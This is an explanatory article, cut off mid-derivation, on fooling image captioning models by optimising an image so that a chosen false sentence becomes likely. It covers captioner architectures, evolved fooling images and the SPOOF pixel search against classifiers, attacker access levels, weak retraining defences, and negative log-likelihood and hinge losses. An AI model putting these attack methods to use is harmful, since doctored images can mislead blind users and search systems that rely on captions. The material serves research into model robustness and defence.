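# Fooling image captioning models: optimising an image so that a chosen sentence becomes likely

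## How captioning models work and what it means to fool one

An image captioning model, or captioner, takes an image and produces a sentence about it, word by word. Such models can describe pictures on the web to blind and visually impaired people, and they help search engines match pictures to written queries. A captioner learns from photographs that people have captioned. Given an image, it can then assign a probability to any sentence made from the words in its vocabulary, including sentences unrelated to the image.

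That last property makes it possible to run the task backwards. Someone picks a target sentence that does not describe the image, then adjusts the image's pixels until the captioner gives that sentence a high probability. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, did this with a photograph of a stop sign. After changes too small for people to notice, the captioner's top caption was "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed."

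### Show and Tell

The captioner in that experiment was a version of *Show and Tell*, one of the first to go from image to sentence with a single trainable network. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) based its design on the machine translation systems of the time, which used one network to turn a sentence into a list of numbers and another to turn those numbers into a sentence in a different language. *Show and Tell* starts with an image instead of a sentence.

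The encoder turns the image into numbers. It is a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters over the image and combines their outputs layer by layer. Vinyals and his co-authors started with a network already trained to classify photographs and used its last hidden layer to summarise the image. The rest of the model therefore receives one feature vector for the whole image.

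The decoder turns features into words. Here it is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. In an LSTM, learned gates control how much of the memory to keep, how much new input to add and how much to pass on. The decoder receives the feature vector first, then a special start word, then the words of the caption in order. At each step from the start word onwards, it gives every word in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A special stop word marks the end of the sentence.

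The model receives the image only once, as a single vector before the first word. Vinyals and colleagues also tried feeding the image in at every step, but got worse captions because the network could then exploit noise in the image and overfitted more easily. Someone trying to fool this model by changing pixels can therefore affect the caption only through that vector.

### The likelihood of a sentence

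Write $I$ for the image and $S = (S_1, \dots, S_N)$ for a sentence, with $S_0$ as the start word and $S_N$ as the stop word. The chain rule of probability breaks the probability of the whole sentence into one factor per word:

$$p(S \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

This product is the sentence likelihood. Suppose that a captioner gives "a" a probability of 0.5 as the first word, "dog" 0.2 after "a", "sleeps" 0.1 after "a dog", and the stop word 0.6 after that. The likelihood of "a dog sleeps" is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.006. In practice people work with the logarithm, which replaces the product with a sum and avoids handling extremely small numbers:

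$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Even a good caption has an extremely small likelihood. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, report a perplexity of about 7 for a captioner with a dictionary of 8,857 words. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverse word probabilities, so the captioner typically gave each word in a human-written caption a probability of about one in seven. A good caption of ten words plus the stop word would then have a likelihood of roughly one in two billion. (Picking all eleven at random from the dictionary would give about one in 10⁴³.) So "highly probable" means something different for a whole sentence than for a single label, and makes sense only in comparison with other sentences for the same image or the same sentence for other images.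 Length also matters, because each extra word multiplies the likelihood by a factor no larger than one. However, the formula allows an optimised image to push every factor close to one, far above what ordinary photographs achieve.

Vinyals and colleagues call their captioner a generative model, which here means that it generates text given an image. The formula contains $p(S \mid I)$, the probability of a sentence given an image, but no $p(I)$, because the captioner does not model how probable the image is.

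### Scoring a sentence and producing one

To compute the likelihood of a given sentence, one feeds the decoder that sentence's earlier words at each step, even if the decoder gave other words a higher probability. This is called teacher forcing, and *Professor Forcing* (2016) credits it to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. Captioning models are normally trained this way, by adjusting their parameters to raise the log-likelihood of a human caption given its photograph. An attack can use the same log-likelihood but hold the parameters fixed and adjust the image. Chen and colleagues also score their target captions with teacher forcing.

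When a captioner describes a new image, it has no given sentence to follow, so each word it produces becomes the input for the next step. Bengio and colleagues point out that a mistake early in the sentence can put the decoder in a state that did not occur in training, which leads to further mistakes. To reduce this problem, they chose at random for each word during training whether to feed in the true word or the model's own. This raised the captioner's score on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 28.8 to 30.6. The dependence on earlier words can also make a fooling attempt fail. If the first word of the target sentence is only the decoder's second choice, the captioner may produce a different sentence, even if the later target words had high probabilities under teacher forcing.

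Ideally a captioner would return the sentence with the highest likelihood, but there are too many possible sentences to check them all. Greedy decoding writes the most probable next word each time, which can miss better sentences. For example, "a" might have probability 0.6 as the first word and "two" 0.4, while the best continuation after "a" has probability 0.3 and the best one after "two" has 0.9. Greedy decoding then returns a sentence of likelihood 0.18 and misses one of 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial sentences, extending each by every possible word, discarding all but the best few, and returning the best complete sentence. A captioner can also sample words at random according to their probabilities, so the same image may get a different caption each time.

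In their first experiments, Vinyals and colleagues kept 20 partial sentences (a beam of 20), and greedy decoding scored about 2 BLEU points lower. Two years later, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016), in a follow-up also titled *Show and Tell*, tried more settings and were surprised to find that a beam of 3 worked best. A wider beam finds sentences to which the model assigns higher probability, so it should improve the captions if likelihood tracks quality. They concluded that either the model had overfitted or likelihood did not match human judgement. With the wide beam, 80% of captions repeated a training caption word for word, compared with 60% with the narrower one.

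Both findings matter to an attacker. The beam width can determine whether the captioner produces the target sentence, so an image that works at one setting may fail at another. And because the captioner so often produces stock captions, a stock caption is presumably an easier target than an unusual sentence.

### Show, Attend and Tell

A single vector for a whole picture loses much of the detail, especially where things are. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) keeps the locations by taking features from a lower layer of the encoder, before the network condenses the image into one vector. The encoder takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 numbers, at three colour values per pixel) and returns a 14 by 14 grid with 512 numbers at each position. The decoder therefore receives 196 feature vectors, $a_1$ to $a_{196}$, each for a different part of the picture, though the parts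 overlap heavily.

Before each word, a small network compares every feature vector with the decoder's previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, the vector that the decoder carries along as it produces the sentence. The comparison yields a score for each position, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$e_{ti} = f_{\text{att}}(a_i, h_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp(e_{ti})}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_{tk})}$$

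These are the attention weights. Because the hidden state depends on the words so far, the weights change from word to word: the part of the image that counts most for "dog" need not be the part that counts most for "grass". In the version with soft attention, the decoder receives the weighted average of all the feature vectors,

$$\hat{z}_t = \sum_{i} \alpha_{ti}\, a_i$$

and computes the word probabilities from this average, its hidden state and the previous word. In the version with hard attention, the model treats the weights as probabilities, draws one position at random and passes on that position's vector alone.

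Xu and colleagues found little difference in caption quality on MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, where hard attention scored 71.8 on BLEU-1 and soft attention 70.7. The choice between them matters more when fooling the model. With soft attention, the sentence likelihood changes smoothly and computably with each pixel, and scoring the same image twice gives the same number. With hard attention, the true likelihood is a sum over every possible sequence of positions, around 10²³ for ten words. Xu and colleagues therefore trained that version on a lower bound of the log-likelihood, which they estimated by sampling positions. An attacker who scores images by the same sampling gets a noisy number and must average several draws or accept the noise.

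The image also has more ways to influence the sentence than in Show and Tell, because it feeds into the model again at every word, through 196 vectors. We can't tell from the architecture alone whether this makes a long target sentence easier or harder to reach. It might help that different regions of the image could each support different words, but the weights depend on the words so far and all the regions have to work together, which might make the task harder.

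### Current vision-language models

The usual captioner today is a vision-language model, a large language model that accepts images as well as text. It still has an encoder and a decoder, but these are now transformers, networks built almost entirely out of attention, instead of convolutional and recurrent networks. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, with a vision transformer as encoder, a small network called a projector, and the language model Qwen3 as decoder. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) explains how these parts connect. The encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, and the projector maps each vector separately into the space that the language model uses for text. The language model then processes the results exactly as if they were tokens, the words or pieces of words it normally takes as input. It still produces its answer one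 token at a time, so the chain rule still applies, but each probability now also depends on the user's prompt, such as a request to describe the picture.

### Fooling images and perturbed photographs

Captioners make many mistakes even on unaltered images. One example in *Show, Attend and Tell* is the caption "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard." Here, fooling a captioner means choosing a sentence beforehand and optimising the image so that the model produces it. Security researchers call this a targeted attack, as opposed to an untargeted attack, in which any wrong output counts as success.

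The optimised image can be one of two kinds. The first is a perturbed photograph, an ordinary picture changed so little that it looks the same to people. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that barely visible changes could make an image classifier assign the wrong class. The stop sign mistaken for a teddy bear is an example of this kind. To succeed, the search must make the target sentence more likely while keeping the image close enough to the original that a person still sees a stop sign.

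A fooling image is one that a model labels or describes confidently but that people do not recognise as anything in particular. The search for one starts from noise, a blank canvas or an abstract pattern, and the result does not have to stay close to an original image or resemble any photograph. The term comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, in which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that looked like television static or repeating patterns and that classifiers assigned to familiar classes with over 99% confidence. When the target is a sentence, the image must not come to look like the thing the sentence describes, because the model would then be right.

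Adversarial research on captioners has focused on perturbed photographs. *CaptionFool* (2026) defines adversarial attacks on captioners as small changes that people cannot perceive, which excludes fooling images. No published experiment seems to have evolved an image from noise to raise the likelihood of a sentence under Show, Attend and Tell. The evidence on fooling images comes from classifiers, and how far it applies to sentences is an open question.

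### What the attacker can find out

How an attacker searches for a fooling image depends on what information the model exposes. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine-learning systems partly by the attacker's knowledge and capabilities, and three levels of access matter most for captioning models.

With gradient access, the attacker has the model itself and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the likelihood of the target sentence. Chen and colleagues used this kind of access. With score access, the attacker can submit images and read the output probabilities but cannot see the model's internals. This is enough for evolutionary search, which needs only a number to compare images. The attacker can also calculate the exact likelihood of the target sentence, provided they can feed in its words and read the probability of each next one.

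With text-only access, the attacker submits an image and gets back only a caption, as a user of a finished product would. The attacker cannot see the target sentence's likelihood, so the search needs a substitute, such as the number of words the caption shares with the target. This is a much coarser guide, because an image can come a good deal closer to producing the target while the caption stays the same, so the attacker cannot detect the progress. *AICAttack* (2024) criticises earlier attacks on captioners for relying on gradients and other internal information, and searches instead with differential evolution, an evolutionary algorithm that needs neither.

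Some attacks fall between these levels. In *I See Dead People*, Lapid and Sipper (2023) used the encoder of a captioner called ViT-GPT2 to steer the model towards captions they chose, without any knowledge of its decoder. This can work because the decoder receives the image only through the encoder's features, so two images with the same features get the same probability for every sentence, however different they look to a person.

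## Evolving images that fool classifiers

The evidence that a search can build a fooling image from scratch comes from image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A classifier assigns logits and probabilities to classes, as a captioner does to words, and the probability of a class is usually called the classifier's confidence in it. Nguyen and colleagues tested two convolutional networks. LeNet, which reads handwritten digits, was trained on the 60,000 training images of the MNIST dataset and misclassified 0.94% of test digits. AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet images, and its first choice was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. The encoder of Show and Tell also began as a photograph classifier, so weaknesses in such networks may well carry over to captioners, but none of the experiments in this section involved a sentence.

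### The MAP-Elites loop

An evolutionary algorithm takes a population of candidates, makes randomly altered copies of them (mutation) and keeps the copies with a better score, called fitness. Here the candidates are images, and an image's fitness for a class is the probability the classifier gives that class. The search therefore needs only these probabilities from the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues could have run a separate search for each class. Instead they used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune set out in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). Its original purpose was to map what is possible across a range of features, for example by finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. In the fooling experiments, the classes took the place of those combinations, and the algorithm kept an archive with one champion image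 per class. It works as follows:

1. Score a set of random images and fill the archive with the best one for each class.
2. Pick an image from the archive at random and mutate a copy of it.
3. Run the copy through the classifier, which returns a probability for every class at once.
4. Wherever the copy scores higher than a class's current champion, put it in the champion's place.
5. Go back to step 2.

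A mutated copy competes in every class, including those where its parent was never the best image. A copy of the best "strawberry" image might score higher as a "bagel" than anything found so far, and the search for bagels then continues from that copy. Lehman, Risi and Clune, in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, describe such images as stepping stones, because a solution to an easy problem can be a good starting point for a harder one. Nguyen and colleagues say that searching for one class at a time gave the same results but used more computation, though they do not show the data.

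Even with a shared archive, the search was expensive in 2014. According to the instructions for *Fooling Code*, the software behind the experiments, a run against LeNet took about five minutes on a four-core machine. A run of 5,000 generations against AlexNet took about four days on 128 cores. (A generation is one round of mutation and scoring for the whole population.)

### Encoding an image as pixels or as a network

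The algorithm mutates an encoding of the image, and the choice of encoding mattered a great deal. The direct encoding stores every pixel value separately. An image for LeNet is 28 by 28 grey values, and an image for AlexNet is 256 by 256 pixels with three numbers each (hue, saturation and brightness), or 196,608 numbers in all. Each number starts at a random value drawn uniformly between 0 and 255. At first each has a 10% chance of mutating, and this rate halves every 1,000 generations. Each mutation is a random change, more likely to be small than large.

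The first copies for AlexNet therefore differed from their parents in almost 20,000 numbers. If the halving continued to the end of a 20,000-generation run, copies made after generation 15,000 differed from their parents in fewer than one number on average, so the last quarter of the run can have achieved very little.

The second encoding is indirect. The algorithm stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour:

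$$(h, s, v) = f(x, y)$$

Running $f$ at every position draws the picture. Each node in the network applies a sine, sigmoid, Gaussian or linear function, and these functions produce regular patterns. A Gaussian such as $e^{-x^2}$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so it makes the left half of the picture mirror the right. A sine of $y$ rises and falls repeatedly, so it repeats a motif from top to bottom. Evolution starts with networks that have no hidden nodes. It gradually adds nodes and also changes the connections, weights and functions. Changing a single weight of a CPPN can redraw the whole image, whereas a mutation of the direct encoding changes pixels independently of each other.

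CPPNs can draw things that people recognise. On the website Picbreeder, visitors evolved CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation, and named the results. When Nguyen and colleagues showed some of these images to a network trained on ImageNet, its top label was often related to the name. The researchers hoped that using a classifier's scores to select images would also produce recognisable pictures.

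### Results on LeNet and AlexNet

Against LeNet, direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to produce images of static that the network assigned to each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. CPPNs reached the same confidence within a few generations. Their images contained more strokes, but people still could not read them as digits. Some patterns recurred in separate runs. Images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and images for "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

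AlexNet was harder to fool with static. Nguyen and colleagues averaged its confidence over ten crops of each image, some of them mirrored, so an image had to fool the network at more than one exact alignment. After 20,000 generations of direct encoding, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, and only 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. Images encoded with CPPNs reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

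For comparison, the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015) gives AlexNet's confidence on 50,000 real photographs. The median was 60.3% overall and 86.7% for the photographs it classified correctly. A typical CPPN image therefore scored about as high as a correctly classified photograph, so nobody could have told the two apart by confidence alone.

The evidence that people find these images unrecognisable is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues judged this themselves and report no test with other viewers. They also concede that some of the images resemble their class once one knows the label, including a chain-link fence, a computer keyboard and a strawberry. Lehman and colleagues later used the same approach to evolve three-dimensional objects, which a classifier had to recognise from six angles. Their user study found that people recognised objects more readily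 when the classifier's confidence was higher. A search for high classifier scores can therefore produce recognisable images instead of fooling ones, particularly when the image has to meet several requirements at once.

### Partial features and repeated patterns

Many of the CPPN images contain some features of their class. The image for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of water, and "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues argue that evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, because the fitness function doesn't reward the rest of the object.

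The same fragment often appears many times in an image. This could be simply because CPPNs produce repetition easily, or because repetition raises the score. Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the images through the network again. In many cases the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies did help. The team concluded that such networks tend to learn local features rather than the overall structure of an object, since a network that had learned the structure ought to give a lower score to an endless field of remote-control buttons. The small drops fit this reading, because if one patch of buttons already supplies most of the evidence, further patches can add only a little.

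Different runs found different images for the same class, so there are many ways to fool the same network. Within a run, related classes often ended up with similar images. One type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, for example, and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog.

### Why dogs and cats were harder

The search did noticeably worse on dogs and cats, which have far more ImageNet classes than cars, for instance. One of two explanations Nguyen and colleagues offer is that the network was trained on so many images of dogs and cats, and devotes so many units to them, that it overfits less on them and is harder to fool. If so, more training data would make networks somewhat harder to fool.

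The other explanation is that softmax makes all the probabilities add up to one, so an image only gets high confidence as a Japanese spaniel if it gets low confidence as a Blenheim spaniel and every other breed. If an image strongly suggests "small dog" and raises the logits of ten breeds equally, none of the ten can exceed 10%, even if the probability of every other class drops to zero. On this view, the network may be just as easy to fool about dogs in general, and the difficulty is in separating one breed from the rest.

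The two explanations are compatible, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test them against each other. Lehman and colleagues had the same trouble with specific breeds in preliminary experiments, and acted on the second explanation. They added broader categories, such as "dog", to the archive and scored an object in each by summing the probabilities of all the classes in that category. The search could then find a dog first and turn it into a particular breed later. Such a sum would also help to separate the explanations. If images easily reached 99% for "dog" but failed for each breed, competition between the classes would be the main obstacle.

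### Whether the images fool other classifiers

To test whether fooling images exploit quirks of one network or features shared by networks trained on the same data, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They evolved CPPN images against one network and showed them to the other. The ImageNet pair assigned the same label to 64.4% of the images on average, and agreement by chance would be rare with 1,000 classes. But both networks gave that label at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the images. The MNIST pair agreed on the label less often (46.0%) but agreed with high confidence more often (27.3%).

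Agreement was much lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. So for most of these images, the label depended on the network they had been evolved against.

An attacker who wants an image to fool several networks can include them all in the search. Nguyen and colleagues used the average confidence of three networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet) as the fitness. This made the search harder, but after 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes still had an image with an average confidence of at least 90%, which requires at least 70% from each network. The median was 65.2%.

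### Retraining on the fooling images

To try to fix the problem, Nguyen and colleagues took CPPN images that had fooled a network, added them to the training data as an extra class called "fooling images", trained a new network and ran the evolution again.

On MNIST this had no lasting effect. They repeated the procedure up to a fifteenth network, by which time fooling images made up about a quarter of the training data. The median confidence of newly evolved images fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it was above 97% for all the others, including 99.15% for the last.

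On ImageNet, by contrast, retraining with 9,000 fooling images in the extra class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network classified ordinary photographs as accurately as before. Retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are themselves simple strokes on a plain background. They also checked what the new network had learned, by showing it 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder. It put 45 of them (64%) in the class of fooling images, although it had never seen CPPN images like them. So it had learned to detect the style that CPPNs produce. This explains why evolving new CPPN images became so difficult, but it gives little reason to expect protection against fooling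 images in another style, and Nguyen and colleagues did not try any on the retrained network. (They thought that a model that also estimates how probable an image is might be harder to fool, but could not test this at the time.)

### A re-implementation on newer networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both kinds of evolution eleven years later. Besides AlexNet, they attacked ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits the image into 16×16-pixel patches. They ran each attack with roughly the original settings and again with a larger budget of 50,000 queries per class (one query is one image run through the network). They also added their own attack, SPOOF. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 classes, in per cent.

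| Attack | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN evolution | 2,000 | 90.81 | 51.62 | 79.48 |
| CPPN evolution | 50,000 | 99.15 | 81.82 | 92.41 |
| Direct evolution | 8,000 | 25.89 | 28.67 | 95.08 |
| Direct evolution | 50,000 | 99.91 | 79.51 | 99.49 |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85 | 98.02 | 99.61 |

With the original settings, the AlexNet figures are close to those of Nguyen and colleagues (88.11% and 21.59%). With the larger budget, static fools AlexNet slightly better than CPPN patterns do, so AlexNet's apparent resistance to static in 2014 came from a search that was too small. Regular patterns reach high confidence sooner, but they aren't necessary for it.

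ResNet-50 was the hardest of the three networks to fool with either kind of evolved image. ViT-B/16, the newest, was by far the easiest to fool with static, reaching a median of 95.08% at a budget that left the two convolutional networks below 30%. But it was harder to fool than AlexNet with CPPN images, so the ranking of the three networks depends on the attack.

### SPOOF, a search that changes one pixel at a time

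SPOOF (Simple Pixel Operations for Out-of-Distribution Fooling) is a hill climber, a search that holds a single candidate image and keeps a change only if it raises the probability of the target class. It starts with a black image. At each step it picks a random pixel and one of the three colour channels, and replaces that value with a random number between 0 and 1. Each class has its own image, and the images never mix, so there is no archive and no stepping stones.

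This crude method, SPOOF, matched or beat evolution in most settings. It brought ResNet-50 to 98.02% confidence, well above what either kind of evolution reached with the same number of queries, and took 35 minutes on a modern GPU, compared with three hours for direct evolution. The resulting image is almost entirely black. SPOOF changed 1.25% of the pixels on ResNet-50 (about 630 of 50,176) and 3.62% on ViT-B/16, where the median confidence passed 95% after 13,700 queries.

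SPOOF's mean confidence was only 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, so it must have done badly on a minority of classes, which the medians don't show. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%, so it can have done badly on very few classes, if any.

The starting image also matters. A white canvas slowed SPOOF down a little, and a canvas of random pixels gave the worst results of the three, possibly because a single changed pixel has less effect among 50,000 random ones than on an empty background.

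These nearly black images are hard to reconcile with the explanation that fooling images work by containing fragments of the class. A CPPN image for "baseball" has visible stitching, while a SPOOF image has scattered coloured dots. The dots may still trigger a feature the network has learned, but not one that a person can see.

### Judging a defence by one attack

Gupta and colleagues also retrained each network with an added class of fooling images, using 10,000 images for training and 2,000 for validation, and then attacked the networks again. SPOOF's confidence was still rising at 50,000 queries, so they allowed it 150,000. The median confidence after retraining, in per cent, was as follows.

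| Attack | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN evolution | 2,000 | 83.97 | 60.05 | 75.42 |
| Direct evolution | 50,000 | 99.72 | 2.60 | 99.95 |
| SPOOF | 150,000 | 97.24 | 99.72 | 99.99 |

Retraining ResNet-50 lowered its median against direct evolution from 79.51% to 2.60%, but SPOOF still reached 99.72% against the retrained model. A test using only direct evolution would have made the retrained model look nearly immune to fooling images.

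The comparison is not entirely fair. SPOOF had three times as many queries, and Gupta and colleagues seem to have retrained a separate copy of the network on each attack's images. If so, the two figures describe different networks. The defence still looks weak, because SPOOF succeeded against a network trained on SPOOF images. Some classes also remained easy to fool with direct evolution, for which the median was 2.60% but the mean was 16.06%.

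A successful attack proves that fooling images exist for a network, but a failed attack shows only that a particular search, with its encoding and budget, did not find any. For example, AlexNet had no defence in 2014, yet images of static reached a median confidence of only 21.59% until a larger search raised the median to 99.91%.

The same caution applies to the most encouraging result, the drop to 11.7% that Nguyen and colleagues measured on ImageNet, because they trained the network on CPPN images and then tested it only with CPPN images. Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining offers no meaningful resilience, but their experiment is too narrow to show this, because they adjusted only the last layer of each network. Nguyen and colleagues trained the whole network for 450,000 steps. That difference may be why CPPN evolution still reached 83.97% on the retrained AlexNet. Neither group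 attacked a fully retrained ImageNet network with a kind of fooling image that was not in its training data, so we can't tell how much of the protection would remain.

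## Scoring an image by the likelihood of a chosen sentence

The evolutionary searches against classifiers tried to raise the probability of one class. A captioner outputs a separate set of probabilities at each word, so the attacker has to decide how to combine them into one score for the sentence. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank two images differently by how close each is to producing the target.

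### Choosing the target sentence

To choose a target sentence for a photograph, Chen and colleagues picked a second photograph at random, ran the captioner on it, and used the resulting caption. They did this rather than write the targets themselves because a captioner only produces sentences like those it was trained on. They say, for example, that a model trained without passive sentences cannot generate one. Their published software works the same way. The user supplies an image to attack and an unrelated image from which the program derives the target.

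This choice guarantees that at least one image, the second photograph, makes the captioner produce the target. If the attack fails, the reason can't be that the sentence was impossible to produce. But it also makes the test easier, because a captioner's own captions are often stock phrases. Success with such targets is weak evidence that the attack would work for sentences the captioner would never produce for an ordinary photograph.

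Every sentence made from the vocabulary has some likelihood for every image, but there may be no image that raises it far enough. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, tried passive sentences and relative clauses as targets for three captioners. (The first author is not the Xu of *Show, Attend and Tell*.) Only Show, Attend and Tell produced a passive sentence, and none of the three produced a relative clause. This was a small test on perturbed photographs, but it is consistent with unfamiliar sentences being harder to make likely.

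Some targets are also out of reach because the decoding software forbids them. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) describes captioners whose beam search must return between 5 and 20 words and cannot use the same word twice in a row or include the placeholder for unknown words. Such a captioner would never output "a very very big dog", even if an image made that sentence extremely likely.

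The starting image also matters. In *Ask, Attend, Attack*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked captioners with text-only access, first collecting words from the captions of slightly altered copies of the photograph. The captioner reproduced almost word for word a target built from those words, "a bird is flying through air". When they used "a giraffe is eating grass", which contained none of the collected words, the caption was "a person is cutting a piece of food". These are single examples, but they suggest that an ordinary sentence can be hard to reach if it is very different from any caption the captioner produces for images similar to the starting image.

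### The negative log-likelihood

The most direct score is the sentence likelihood itself. Chen and colleagues take its logarithm and reverse the sign, which gives a loss, a number to make as small as possible:

$$L_{\text{NLL}}(I) = -\log p(S \mid I)$$

Teacher forcing supplies the earlier words. To attack a photograph $I$ they add a penalty for changing it and minimise

$$c \cdot L(I + \delta) + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2$$

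where $\delta$ is the change to the pixels and $c$ sets how much the sentence counts against the size of the change. A search for a fooling image can drop the second term. An evolutionary search that only compares images can also skip the logarithm, because the image with the higher likelihood always has the higher log-likelihood too.

In this invented example, the target sentence is "a dog on a beach". The first image is plain grey, and a search produced the second.

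| Word | Probability, grey image | Loss, grey image | Probability, optimised image | Loss, optimised image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| dog | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| on | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| a | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| beach | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| stop word | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Whole sentence | 0.00000672 | 11.91 | 0.122 | 2.10 |

The sentence's probability is the product of the individual probabilities, and its loss is the sum of the individual losses, apart from rounding. The optimised image makes the sentence about 18,000 times as likely as the grey one does.

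Most of that gain comes from the words "dog" and "beach". On the grey image, they contribute 8.5 of the total loss of 11.9, while the two articles and the stop word together contribute 1.1. If the target ended in a rarer word, with a probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, the loss would start 6.9 higher. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) warns of a related effect in current models, which may assign higher scores to more common texts whatever the image. One target sentence may therefore get a higher likelihood than another simply because it is more common. This doesn't affect a search with a single fixed target, since every candidate image is scored on the same sentence.

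Longer sentences also score lower. *Guiding Long-Short Term Memory for Image Caption Generation* (Jia, Fernando and colleagues, 2015) corrects for this by normalising the log-likelihood by length. For a fixed target, dividing the loss by the number of words does not change which image is best, though it does change the balance with the penalty on $\delta$. But a longer target needs a higher probability per word to reach the same likelihood. For a likelihood of 0.5, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the words and the stop word must be 0.89 for a five-word sentence and 0.97 for a twenty-word sentence.

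In Show and Tell, the position of an unusual word may matter too. Jia and colleagues argue that the influence of the image, which enters only at the start, fades as the sentence goes on, so the decoder may write the end of a long caption almost "blindly". Xu and colleagues found that later words were harder to force in Show and Tell. An attacker would therefore do better with "a giraffe standing in a field" than with a sentence in which "giraffe" is the tenth word.

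### The hinge loss

The captioner may not produce the target sentence even when its likelihood is high. Suppose that on the optimised image, after "a dog", the target's next word, "on", has a probability of 0.4, but "running" has 0.5. Greedy decoding then chooses "running" and doesn't produce the target, even though the target has become 18,000 times as likely.

Greedy decoding can also produce the target from an image with a lower likelihood. Suppose that on another image each of the six target words (counting the stop word) has a probability of 0.5, and no other word exceeds 0.1 at any position. The likelihood is only 0.016, about an eighth of the optimised image's 0.122, but greedy decoding produces the target. The log-likelihood therefore ranks these two images in the wrong order for an attacker who faces a greedy decoder. It increases by the same amount whenever a word's probability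 doubles, whether "beach" goes from 0.01 to 0.02, which leaves the caption unchanged, or "on" goes from 0.4 to 0.8, which makes it the most likely word.

Chen and colleagues propose a second loss that looks at rank instead. Write $z_t^{(k)}$ for the logit of word $k$ at step $t$, again with the target's own earlier words as input. Then

$$L_{\text{hinge}}(I) = \sum_{t} \max\Big\{-\epsilon,\ \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\Big\}$$

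The inner difference is the highest score among the other words minus the target word's score. It is positive when another word scores higher and negative when the target word scores highest. The term is a hinge loss because it stays at $-\epsilon$ once the target word leads by the margin $\epsilon$ or more. After that, the search can improve only on the other words in the sentence.

The difference between two logits at the same step equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The term for "on" is therefore ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22, and its positive value shows that the caption departs from the chosen sentence at this word, because another word is more likely. An attacker with score access can calculate the loss from the probabilities, without seeing the logits.

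In most of their experiments Chen and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1, so a target word's term reaches its minimum of −1 once the word is about 2.7 times as probable as its strongest rival. The two articles and the stop word in the example each have a probability of 0.9, which leaves at most 0.1 for any rival, so their terms are already −1. "Beach", with 0.6, might still face a rival with 0.4. Its term would then be −0.41, and the search would keep trying to make "beach" more probable relative to that rival.

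### Checking the derivation

Chen and colleagues reach the hinge loss by a route that contains an error. They begin with the goal that the target should have the highest log-likelihood of all possible captions, and write out the softmax:

$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \Big[ z_t^{(S_t)} - \log \sum_{k} \exp z_t^{(k)} \Big]$$

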